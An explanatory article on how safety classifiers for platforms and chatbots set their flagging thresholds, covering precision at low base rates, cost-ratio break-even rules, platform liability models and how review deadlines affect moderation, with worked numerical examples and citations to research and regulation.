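# How penalties and deadlines shift the thresholds of AI safety classifiers

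## What is a safety classifier's threshold, and in what two ways can it be wrong?

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of content, or the person behind it, poses a risk. Social networks run classifiers on posts and images, and AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and answers. The classifier usually produces a numerical score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at or above which an item is flagged for action. Lowering the threshold flags more items.

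One example is Iris Content Guard, an open model that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026. It reads a request to an AI assistant, with or without the assistant's answer, and produces 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each kind of harm in its policy, such as chemical weapons or fraud. If any score reaches 0.5, the item counts as flagged. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) describe 0.5 as only a starting point and advise users to pick thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

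Other classifiers are language models that write the verdict "safe" or "unsafe", and they assign a probability to each word before writing either one. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities as scores when they compared 20 safeguard models in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. They also note that some commercial services return only Low, Medium or High, or a whole number from 0 to 7. Customers of these services have only a few thresholds to choose from.

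### From score to action

A classifier's score has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it. A platform may remove a post, or stop an upload before anyone sees it. An AI company may block a prompt before its model answers, or withhold the answer. An age-prediction system scores an account instead of a single item, and the company treats users whose accounts score above the threshold as minors, with fewer features and stricter filters. A firm may also report a person to the police or to a child-protection body.

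A mistake affects the user differently in each case. Someone whose harmless prompt is blocked can rephrase it and try again. An adult whom the system takes for a child may have to prove their age. Once a firm mistakenly reports a user to the authorities, it no longer controls what happens to the report, and the user can't undo it by appealing to the platform.

Firms do not have to act on every flag automatically. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free classifier, lists filtering, human review and intervention with the account as possible uses. It advises developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions. In one common arrangement, a firm acts immediately on the highest scores, ignores the lowest, and sends the middle range, called the review band, for a closer check.

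### Misses and false alarms

A classifier can miss a harmful item (a false negative) or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one (a false positive). A false alarm causes over-removal when it leads a platform to take down content that the law or the platform's own rules allow, and over-refusal when it leads an AI model or its filter to decline a harmless request.

No threshold can eliminate both errors if the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap, and in practice they do. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), on algorithms for passenger screening and watch lists, says that some harmless people will score higher than some dangerous ones, however accurate the algorithm is. The same problem arises with content. OpenAI gives the example of a frame from a war film, which its classifier scores at 0.86 for violence. The score correctly reflects what the picture contains, but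 a platform that allows war films would be wrong to remove the frame.

The two errors are easiest to see as counts. Ovalle and colleagues report that Iris Content Guard catches 78.6% of harmful requests on their test set when its threshold is set to flag at most 5% of safe ones. Suppose a company runs it at that threshold on 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
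|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 786 | 214 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 (false alarms) | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,736 | 94,264 | 100,000 |

Four rates come out of this table.

- The base rate is the share of all items that are really harmful: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 786 out of 1,000, or 78.6%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 4,950 out of 99,000, or 5%.
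- Precision is the share of flagged items that are really harmful: 786 out of 5,736, or about 14%.

So a classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless request in twenty is nonetheless wrong about six flags in every seven.

### Why rare harms give low precision

The cause is the base rate. For every harmful request in the example there are 99 harmless ones. Five per cent of 99 is nearly five false alarms, against less than one harmful request caught. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites for testing detectors, gives the general formula. With base rate r, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

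precision = rR / (rR + (1 − r)F).

A fixed classifier's precision changes with the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, while its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. With the recall and false-alarm rate from the table, precision is 94% if 1 in 2 requests is harmful, 64% if 1 in 10 is, 14% if 1 in 100 is, and about 1.5% if 1 in 1,000 is.

This matters for reading test results because many test sets are half harmful and half harmless. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, points out that a moderator can learn very little from precision on such a balanced set about how many real flags will be wrong. The difference between precision on a balanced set and precision in real use can change which classifier looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's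 alerts would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble that combines several detectors, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is more than nine times as high.

The base rate also depends on whom a firm or a state decides to scan. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, an analysis of the European Union's plans for scanning private messages, attributes the large volume of false positives to scanning everyone without suspicion. If the same software scanned only a group that already gave grounds for suspicion, the base rate would be higher, and so would the precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same argument about flags that a particular person may turn violent. It also objects that major validation studies of the risk tools courts use before trial typically publish an overall accuracy measure but rarely the precision at the threshold in use.

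Low precision can be less harmful than it sounds. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), experts who rechecked a language model's false positives typically found content close to the policy line, and seldom plainly innocent content. The harm also depends on what happens after a flag. Six wrong flags in seven may be tolerable if each flag takes a reviewer ten seconds, but would be hard to defend if each one sent a person's name to the police.

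### One classifier, many thresholds

At a threshold of 0, a classifier flags everything, so its recall and false-alarm rate are both 100%. If the threshold is above every score, both rates are zero. Each threshold in between gives one pair of rates, and together the pairs form the operating curve, also called the ROC curve. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan distinguish between two ways of improving a yes-or-no diagnosis. One is to make the test more accurate, which improves the curve, and the other is to choose a more useful threshold, which is a point on the curve. Improving the curve usually takes new data or a new model, whereas a firm can change a threshold in an afternoon.

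A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of error a classifier makes more often. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked several language models whether to flag each item in the same balanced set. Llama-3.1-8B was 54% accurate and OLMo-2-7B 68%, but they tended to make opposite errors. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

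Some classifiers give their owner few usable thresholds to choose from. A guard model that reasons in words before its verdict tends to be almost certain of that verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were 0 or 1, and limiting its false alarms to 1% left it with only about a tenth of its recall. Ovalle and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. At default settings, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly equalled Iris Content Guard on harmful requests, but under the 5% limit it caught 46.6% of them, while Iris caught 78.6%.

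If a classifier's scores are calibrated, they can be read as probabilities, so about 20% of the items with a score of 0.2 are harmful. A firm can then work out its best threshold directly from the costs of the two errors. If the scores are not calibrated, a threshold of 0.2 does not correspond to a 20% chance of harm. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested models whose makers offer their scores as probabilities. With calibrated scores, at most 15% of the items scoring below 0.15 should be harmful. For OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, the share was 43% on one moderation test set. Two thirds of that test set was harmful, far more than in ordinary traffic, so the figure does not apply to a live service, but it does show that a model's scores can stop matching the actual rates of harm when the mix of items changes.

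Poor calibration is often easy to repair. Hu cut the calibration error of six models by a factor of 2.8 to 6 with a one-number correction for each. No decisions changed because the correction stretches or squeezes the scores around 0.5, which was the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2, the same correction would change which items the classifier flags.

### Thresholds without a visible number

A chatbot can also refuse a request without a separate classifier. Its developer trained it on examples of requests to decline and requests to answer. The finished model has no risk score with a cut-off, but it behaves roughly as if it did.

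*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 requests, each in three wordings. The requests ranged over five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. The models refused 0.3% of the "borderline" requests at level three and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones at level four. Each model treated between 18 and 75 of the 300 requests inconsistently and refused the rest almost always or almost never. The jump in refusals between levels three and four is about what a threshold would produce, though three wordings per request are too few to show exactly how steep the change is.

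A model's choice to refuse or answer reflects a graded tendency that researchers can measure. *Steering to Say No* (2026) computes a refusal score from the probabilities of words such as "Sorry" at the start of a model's answer. Developers normally alter a model's readiness to refuse by changing the proportion of refusals in its training data and retraining it. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) instead made the threshold adjustable. They trained a model to put a special marker before every refusal, then had it refuse whenever the marker's probability exceeded a threshold they chose. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, the model objected at a low threshold that H. G. Wells wrote it, but answered "1952" at a high one. Raising the threshold from low to high produced an operating curve, as it does for an ordinary classifier.

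The comparison is imperfect because a trained model may react to an alarming word rather than to any estimate of risk. Its implicit threshold describes how it behaves and isn't a part that an engineer could point to.

Hash matching compares a file's fingerprint, or hash, with a list of fingerprints of known files. Cryptographic hashing has no threshold, since only an identical file matches, and changing a single pixel defeats it. Perceptual hashing gives similar pictures similar fingerprints, so it needs a threshold for how much two fingerprints can differ and still match. PDQ, an open-source perceptual hash from Facebook, turns a picture into 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of them on average, and its developers regard a difference of 30 or less as a confident match. Allowing a larger difference is equivalent to lowering a classifier's threshold, because the system catches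 more altered copies and also more unrelated pictures. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) therefore examines the distances between unrelated images and the distances between an image and its variants. Wherever these two sets of distances overlap, any cut-off trades misses against false alarms.

### Who sets the threshold

The firm that runs the classifier usually sets the threshold, sometimes by accepting the maker's default without much thought. Regulators may tell it what to consider. In its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, expects many platforms to use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. Each provider chooses its own balance between precision and recall, but it should consider the risk of harm on its service, the proportion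 of detections that are false positives, and how well its systems identify those false positives. It should also review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how it chose it. Under the measure, it does not have to publish that record.

Few firms volunteer their thresholds. OpenAI's guide gives none, so its customers have to guess. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on the company's forum, a developer describes an image the classifier flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. In the guide's war-film example, a score of 0.38 for *graphic* violence produced no flag. Unless OpenAI changed the model in between, the thresholds differ by category and at least one is well below 0.5.

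Firms have some plausible reasons to keep their thresholds secret. Anyone who knows the threshold can alter a file until it scores just below it. Publishing the threshold alongside the classifier's recall would also amount to admitting how many harmful items the firm has decided to let through, which a plaintiff's lawyer could use against it. Outsiders would learn little from the number alone. OpenAI warns that it will keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, so a threshold can stay at 0.5 while the share of content it flags rises or falls.

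Whoever sets the threshold chooses a mixture of misses and false alarms, but may not be penalized for both. Ofcom (2026) warned in September that platforms that fail in their duties on illegal intimate images could face fines of up to 10% of their global annual revenue. Its code also protects users when platforms remove their lawful pictures by mistake, mainly through reviews and appeals. How does a firm set its threshold when the law, the courts or the public punish one error and barely punish the other?

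## How far should the threshold move when misses cost more than false alarms?

How far the threshold should move depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. If missing a harmful item is as bad as raising 100 false alarms, a firm should flag everything with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, even though most of what it flags will be harmless.

### The break-even probability

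Suppose an item is harmful with probability q. If the firm flags it, the flag is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm. If the firm lets it through, the expected cost is q × the cost of a miss. These two amounts are equal when q is at the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

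If a miss carries k times the penalty of a false alarm, the break-even probability that an item is harmful is 1/(1 + k). Above that probability, flagging the item has the lower expected penalty, and below it, letting the item through does. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the two penalties and is 50% when they are equal.

The usual machine learning reference for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Ling and Sheng's *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008) restates it in the form above. Each cost in the formula is a difference. The cost of a miss, for example, is how much worse it is to let a harmful item through than to flag it. If every flag takes up a reviewer's time, this lowers the cost of a miss and raises the cost of a false alarm.

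Elkan points out that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may rightly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his illustrative figures, approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because it annoys the customer. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud reaches 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it reaches 2%. A single threshold would be wrong for most payments, and likewise for most posts on a platform where some have ten readers and others ten million.

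Psychologists know the same trade-off from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) credits David Green and John Swets with its formal version. In the theory, an observer sorts ambiguous evidence into two categories, such as angry and calm faces, by picking a cut-off on the scale of evidence. The best cut-off depends on how common each category is and how serious each kind of error is.

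Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) give an example from breast cancer diagnosis in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer is at least 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarms 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those numbers to 95 and 50. By the break-even formula, 5% is the right threshold if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 2% is right if it is 49 times as bad.

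### A million items

How much a classifier's errors change with the cost ratio depends on how well it separates harmful items from harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, a platform scores a million items, of which 10,000 are harmful. The harmless items' scores form a bell curve, and the harmful items' scores form another of the same width, centred two standard deviations higher. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* uses the same pair of curves to illustrate the theory.

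With these curves, a randomly chosen harmful item outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 92% of the time. Current products perform similarly. On one moderation test set, Messoudi and Mansar measured rates of 77% to 96% for the models they tested.

Let x be an item's score, measured in standard deviations above the average harmless item. The odds that the item is harmful are the starting odds of 1 to 99 multiplied by the ratio of the heights of the two curves at x, which is e^(2x − 2). At the break-even probability the odds are 1 to k, so the best threshold is

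x = 1 + ½ ln(99/k).

| Cost ratio k | Break-even probability | Threshold x | Harmful items caught, of 10,000 | False alarms, of 990,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.30 | 970 | 480 | 67% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.15 | 4,400 | 16,000 | 22% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.99 | 8,400 | 158,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −0.16 | 9,800 | 556,000 | 1.7% |

Each tenfold increase in the ratio of the miss penalty to the false-alarm penalty catches fewer additional harmful items than the one before. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 catches 4,000 more, with about 36 additional false alarms for each. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 catches another 1,400, with about 280 additional false alarms for each, and the platform then flags 56% of its users' harmless posts. If a miss really is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, using this classifier that way still minimizes the total harm from both kinds of error.

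A better classifier, with curves three standard deviations apart instead of two, would reduce false alarms at a cost ratio of 1,000 from 556,000 to 231,000 and catch slightly more of the harmful items.

The best threshold also depends on the base rate. Suppose only 1,000 of the million items are harmful and the cost ratio is 100. The break-even probability is still 1%, because it depends only on costs. But an item now needs a higher score to reach a 1% chance of being harmful, so the best threshold rises from 0.99 to 2.15, the same as for a cost ratio of 10 when harm was ten times as common. Ling and Sheng give the general rule that base rates and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the proportion of harmful items has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) apply this to the philosophical argument that scientists should demand less evidence when an error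 would be dangerous. They conclude that values alone don't determine how much less, since the answer also depends on the base rate.

Changing the mix of harmful and harmless training examples can have the same effect as moving the threshold, so a developer can also build the cost ratio into the training data. For a ratio of 100, it would keep one in every 100 harmless examples, train the classifier on the remaining data, and leave the threshold at 0.5. Elkan proved the general formula for this but argued that rebalancing has little effect on some standard types of classifier, and recommended moving the threshold instead. Where rebalancing works, it is another reason outsiders learn little from a threshold alone, since the training data may already account for the cost ratio.

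### Fixing one error rate instead

Few firms could say what a miss costs them. In the 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a rule that doesn't require knowing the costs, which is to cap one error rate and then make the other as low as possible. With false alarms limited to 5% of harmless items, the classifier in the example catches 6,400 harmful items and raises 49,500 false alarms. If a firm instead limits misses by requiring the classifier to catch 95% of harmful items, it has to accept about 358,000 false alarms.

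Researchers often compare classifiers under the same limit on false alarms, because otherwise one can look better merely by flagging more. *Iris Content Guard*'s figures under a 5% limit are an example. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) retunes two ways of filtering a chatbot to the same ceiling on how many harmless requests each may refuse, then compares how many unsafe requests get answered. The harmless requests are the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest test set, which sound dangerous but aren't.

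A ceiling on either error rate implies a cost ratio between misses and false alarms. In the million-item example, a 5% limit on false alarms gives the same threshold as a cost ratio of 27, and a requirement of 95% recall gives the same threshold as a ratio of 360. A legislator who requires 95% recall has in effect decided that one miss is as bad as 360 false alarms, probably without thinking of it that way.

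The two rules also respond differently when harm becomes rarer. If the share of harmful items falls from 1% to 0.1%, a firm that follows the break-even rule raises its threshold. A firm with a 5% limit on false alarms keeps the same threshold, and its false alarms for each harmful item caught rise from about 8 to 78.

In a variant, Messoudi and Mansar limit the share of harmful items among those a system lets through, then let through as many items as the limit permits. This constrains the system on their test sets, where between 44% and 67% of the moderation and safety items are harmful. A 5% limit would have no effect on a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, because the platform could meet it with its classifier switched off.

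### Whose costs count

A platform chooses its threshold by the costs that fall on the platform. Grimmelmann and Zhang (2023), in *An Economic Model of Online Intermediary Liability*, work out what follows from this. In the simplest version of their model, a platform must either host or remove each item and can't investigate it first. It sees only the probability λ that the item is harmful. Hosting an item has three possible consequences:

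- The platform earns revenue p.
- Society as a whole gains a benefit s.
- If the item is harmful, somebody else suffers harm h.

Removing the item brings all three to zero. Grimmelmann and Zhang assume that s is always larger than p, because some of a post's value goes to people who pay the platform nothing for it. They also assume that h is larger than s, so removing any item that is in fact harmful would leave society better off. They then line up all content from the most innocuous to the worst. Along this line, revenue and benefit fall, the probability of harm rises from 0 to 1, and the size of the harm stays the same.

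Society gains from hosting an item as long as its benefit, s, exceeds its expected harm, λh, so the socially best cut-off is λ = s/h. The break-even formula gives the same result. Removing a harmless item loses s and hosting a harmful one loses h − s, so the break-even probability is s/(s + h − s) = s/h. The greater the harm, the lower the probability of harm that society should tolerate.

Under strict liability, the platform pays for all the harm its content does. It will host an item as long as its own revenue covers the expected damages, so its cut-off is λ = p/h. Since p is smaller than s, this cut-off is always lower than the socially best one, and the platform removes too much. Grimmelmann and Zhang count as excess only what the platform removes beyond the socially best cut-off, which itself removes some harmless items.

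The million-item example shows how large the excess could be. Suppose each post is worth 10 cents to the platform and $1 to society, and each harmful post does $100 of harm. The socially best threshold is a 1% chance of harm, but a strictly liable platform sets its threshold at 0.1%. These thresholds nearly match the last two rows of the table. Moving from 1% to 0.1% removes 1,400 more harmful posts, which spares society about $140,000 of harm, but it also removes nearly 400,000 more harmless posts, worth about $400,000 to society.

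With complete immunity from liability, the platform ignores λh and hosts whatever brings in revenue, so it may host too much or too little. It may host vicious rumours that attract readers and advertising, even though they ruin somebody's life and society would be better off without them. It may also remove footage of a massacre that the public has good reason to see, because advertisers refuse to appear beside it and the platform loses money on it.

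Legal scholars call the excess removal under liability "collateral censorship", because an intermediary suppresses other people's lawful speech to protect itself. Grimmelmann and Zhang's model confirms an explanation they credit to the legal scholar Felix Wu, that excess removal requires both imperfect information and benefits that the platform does not capture. If the platform knew for certain which items were harmful, it would remove only those. If it captured the whole benefit of every post, p would equal s. It would still remove some harmless posts by mistake, but no more than it should.

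Both conditions usually hold for online speech. A plumbing video helps people who see a copy elsewhere or hear about it from a friend, but the platform earns nothing from them. Posting is also typically worth more to the user than to the platform. Users also usually know things the platform doesn't, such as whether their accusation of corruption against a politician has a basis.

Liability for misses can make a platform remove less. In 1991 an American court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material that it neither knew nor had reason to know about. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy could be liable for users' posts because it chose to exercise editorial control. Under these decisions, a platform risked liability for the posts it missed if it moderated, but not if it removed nothing. In the model, a platform in this position may earn more by not moderating at all. The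 Prodigy decision was part of the background to Section 230, the 1996 American law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

### When a low threshold is right

A low threshold is not in itself evidence of a bad incentive. Ling and Sheng give the example of a bomb on an aircraft. Missing a bomb is so much worse than searching an innocent passenger that airports search nearly everyone. A threshold is too low only if it treats misses as worse, relative to false alarms, than they really are, counting the effects on everyone.

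How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on the kind of harm. A threshold well under 1% may be reasonable for requests that could help somebody make a chemical weapon, but it would be hard to defend for mild insults. It also depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm. If a false alarm only makes a user rephrase a question, which does 1 unit of harm, the break-even probability is 0.1%. If it sends the police to an innocent person's home, which does 500 units, the break-even probability is 33%.

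A firm can do a lot of harm by either overestimating or underestimating how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Take the million items again, and suppose that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 10. Errors at the best threshold do 72,000 units of harm in total, compared with 100,000 with no classifier. If the firm sets its threshold as if a miss did 1,000 units of harm, the total rises to 558,000, so its users would be better off with no classifier. If a miss really does 1,000 units of harm and the firm treats it as doing 10, the total is 5.6 million, about eight times what it would be at the best threshold for that case.

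Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, think that platforms generally bear too little of the harm. Many victims don't use the platform, so it loses no business when they suffer. The people who post the harmful material often can't afford to pay damages. Platforms earn money from engagement even when it is harmful, and automated monitoring has made prevention more feasible than it was when Congress passed Section 230. Spier and Van Loo conclude that economics does not support a broad shield against liability, though they also think lawmakers should weigh how liability could discourage innovation.

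Spier and Van Loo's conclusion is compatible with Grimmelmann and Zhang's proof. Strict liability goes too far, but it can still be better than immunity, since either rule can do more damage in the model. Grimmelmann and Zhang find the case for immunity strongest where platforms capture little of the benefit of speech, where they can't easily tell harmful content from harmless, and where harmful content loses them money anyway. They think this describes many kinds of moderation. Spier and Van Loo doubt the last two points. The disagreement is largely about facts, and the facts may be changing. As classifiers get better at telling harmful content from harmless, strict liability leads to less excess removal, which weakens one of the main arguments for immunity.

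### From a fine to a cost per item

A firm's expected penalty for a miss is the statutory fine multiplied by the chance that the miss leads to it. Suppose the fine for leaving up an illegal post is $1 million, and one miss in 10,000 ends in a fine. The expected penalty is then $100 per miss. If wrongly removing a post costs the platform 10 cents, the cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm is about 1,000.

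This fine costs the firm $100 on average for each harmful post it misses, which equals the harm the post did in the earlier example. The firm still removes too many posts, because it loses only 10 cents when it removes a harmless post that is worth $1 to society. To correct the firm's threshold through the fine alone, a legislator would have to cut the fine to about $100,000. Alternatively, the legislator could make false alarms cost the firm more.

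If regulators fine a company $1 million for one in 10,000 misses, the expected fine per miss is the same as if they fine it $100,000 for one in 1,000. The company's managers may not see the two as equal. Prospect theory, which Lynn and colleagues summarize, describes how people choose between gambles. It holds that people give very small probabilities too much weight and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. The theory is based on individuals' choices, and a compliance department that calculates expected fines may be less prone to these biases. But if managers do reason this way, a rare and enormous fine would lead them to lower the threshold further than its expected value warrants.

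The chance of being caught also varies from item to item. A harmful post that a newspaper finds is much more likely to lead to a fine than one that a few hundred people see in a private group. A firm that responds only to expected penalties would set a lower threshold for the kinds of content that journalists and regulators look for, which may not be the most harmful kinds.

Some laws penalize a firm for failures of its whole system instead of for single items. The British fines of up to 10% of global revenue, for example, are for failing in a duty. Under such a law, the cost of one more miss is the fine multiplied by how much that miss raises the chance of being found in breach. Suppose a firm could be fined $1 billion. If catching 1,000 more harmful items a year would cut the chance of a fine from 2% to 1%, catching each item is worth $10,000 to the firm. If the firm is already doing far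 more than the regulator requires, catching the same 1,000 items might cut the chance only from 0.02% to 0.01%, and then catching each one is worth $100.

The largest fines do not always move the threshold the most. A firm that comfortably meets a clear standard has little reason to lower its threshold further. If the standard is vague, a firm doesn't know exactly what it requires and will want to leave a wide margin. If the regulator mainly examines procedures and records, a firm can reduce its risk by writing better records, without changing the threshold.

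### When the score is not a probability

The break-even rule can give the wrong threshold if the classifier's score is not an accurate probability of harm. The most common reason for this is a change in the base rate. Elkan derived a correction, which is simplest to express in odds. It multiplies the odds implied by the score by the new odds of harm in the population, then divides by the old odds. For example, a developer might calibrate a classifier on a test set that is half harmful, and a platform might use it where 1% of items are harmful. A score of 0.9 would mean odds of 9 to 1 on the test set but 9 to 99 on the platform, which is a probability of about 8%.

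A firm that skips this correction can set its threshold far from where it intended. With a cost ratio of 100, it should flag items whose probability of harm is at least 1%, which is a score of about 0.5 on the uncorrected scale. If it applies a threshold of 0.01 to the uncorrected scores, the million-item classifier raises 894,000 false alarms instead of 158,000. Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful items has changed. If users have also begun to post new kinds of harmful material, the firm has to recalibrate.

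Poor calibration like that Messoudi and Mansar found in GPT-6-Luna also puts the threshold in the wrong place. Across all their tests, when they set the threshold equal to the share of harmful items they were willing to let through, the actual share exceeded that limit about half the time.

A firm doesn't need calibrated scores if higher scores go with greater danger. It can try different thresholds on a labelled sample and keep the one with the lowest total cost, a method Ling and Sheng call empirical thresholding. That threshold holds only for the classifier the firm tested. *RISA* (2026) tests a range of refusal thresholds on several language models and concludes that no single hand-picked value can replace a threshold calibrated for each model.

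Messoudi and Mansar test a stricter procedure called Learn Then Test. It tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order on a labelled sample, checking whether chance alone could explain a result within the limit. It stops at the first candidate that fails and uses the most permissive one that passed. The procedure reduced the share of cases over the limit to 7.8%. If no candidate passes, the system treats every item as harmful, so a firm with too little data blocks everything.

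A lower threshold is harder to check because fewer of the items near it are harmful. A firm with a cost ratio of 1,000 needs to know whether one in 1,000 items near its threshold is harmful. If that rate is correct and the firm labels 3,000 of these items, it will find three harmful ones on average, and about one time in 20 it will find none.

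## What does a deadline change?

A platform that is unsure about a post can pay a reviewer to look at it before deciding. A deadline may leave too little time for this. The platform then has to guess, so it removes more acceptable posts and leaves up more harmful ones, even if the penalties for these mistakes stay the same.

### The review band

Grimmelmann and Zhang add this third option to their model of platform liability. For a cost c, the platform can find out for certain whether an item is harmful, then remove it if it is and host it if it isn't. As before, the platform earns p from an item it hosts. If the item is harmful, which has probability λ, a strictly liable platform pays damages of h. Its expected profit depends on what it does:

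- Hosting the item unread brings in p − λh.
- Removing it unread brings in nothing.
- Checking it brings in (1 − λ)p − c, because the platform pays for every check but earns revenue only from items that turn out to be harmless.

Checking is more profitable than hosting unread when λ is above c/(h − p), and more profitable than removing unread when λ is below 1 − c/p. The review band lies between these two probabilities.

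With p = 1, h = 100 and c = 0.2, the band runs from 0.2/99, or about 0.2%, to 80%. The platform hosts anything with a risk below the band and removes anything with a risk above it, without checking either.

If a deadline rules out checks, the platform goes back to a single cut-off at p/h, which is 1%. Without review, it removes items with a risk of 1% to 80%, including harmless ones that a reviewer would have cleared, and leaves up items with a risk of 0.2% to 1%, including harmful ones that a reviewer would have caught.

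With the million-item classifier from the earlier example, the numbers are as follows.

| | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 427,000 | 0 |
| Items removed unread | 270 | 165,000 |
| Misses, of 10,000 harmful items | 360 | 1,590 |
| False alarms, of 990,000 harmless items | 33 | 157,000 |

The model doesn't include reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers got 5% of their checks wrong, there would be about 830 misses and 21,000 false alarms, still far fewer than without checks.

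Real posts show a similar pattern. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on a representative sample of one day's tweets from 2022. Every threshold that caught most of the hate speech also flagged many harmless tweets. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers who started at the top would find many of them. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech.

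### What a check is worth

A deadline can make checks expensive, because the firm has to pay for night shifts and spare staff, but it rarely makes them impossible. If haste tripled the cost of a check to 0.6, the platform in the example would still check items with a risk between 0.6% and 40%. This range disappears only when a check costs 0.99, almost as much as the post earns.

A deadline may change nothing for some platforms, because they would not pay for human review anyway. Tonneau and colleagues assume a reviewer's wage of $20 an hour, so at 100 items an hour each check costs 20 cents. A platform that earns 10 cents from a post would never pay 20 cents to find out whether it can stay up. Under strict liability, the platform would remove every risky post without review, with or without a deadline. Under complete immunity, it would not review posts either, since it pays nothing for the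 harm they cause.

Society would want more checking than the platform does. Replacing the platform's revenue with the post's full benefit to society in Grimmelmann and Zhang's formulas gives the range of harm probabilities in which checking is best for society. If the post in the example is worth 10 to society instead of 1, this range runs from 0.2% to 98%. When checks are possible, the platform and society disagree mostly about posts that are probably harmful. When a deadline rules out checks, the platform's cut-off is 1% and society's is 10%, so they disagree about all the posts in between, most of which are harmless.

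### When does the clock bind?

Whether reviewers can meet a deadline depends on how fast items arrive and how fast they can check them. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites an estimate that moderators at large platforms handle 600 to 800 items a day, which is 75 to 100 an hour over an eight-hour shift.

If 20 reviewers each check 100 items an hour, the team can check 2,000 an hour. On a normal day 1,800 items arrive each hour, and the team keeps up. If news of a violent attack raises that to 6,000 an hour for five hours, the backlog grows to 20,000 items, and the last to arrive waits ten hours.

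A 24-hour deadline makes no difference here, because reviewers reach every item in time. With a one-hour deadline, 18,000 of the surge's 30,000 items pass their deadline unread. The firm would need 50 reviewers to check every item in time, but on a normal day it has work for only 18.

A short deadline requires spare capacity even without a surge. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built for its review queues. In one test, a change in assignments gave a team about 3% more work, which raised the share of time its reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6% and the average wait from about 3 minutes to 22.

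Deadlines also affect which items reviewers see first. One of Facebook's simulated queues ranked items by the sum of their estimated chance of needing escalation and a term that grew with waiting time. When Makhijani and colleagues gave waiting time more weight, fewer items exceeded the internal time limits, but the escalated items waited longer. A firm that faces a fine for each late decision has a reason to choose that setting, and reviewers may then see a mild insult near its deadline before a new threat of violence.

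Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that a review band with fixed limits wastes reviewers' time when few items arrive and overwhelms them when many do. They propose sending an item to review only if the expected loss from trusting the classifier is greater than the loss from making other items wait. The review band then narrows as the queue grows. They also point out that reviewers' decisions become the classifier's training data. A firm that stops reviewing items during a surge therefore loses the labels it would need to estimate how many of its removals were wrong.

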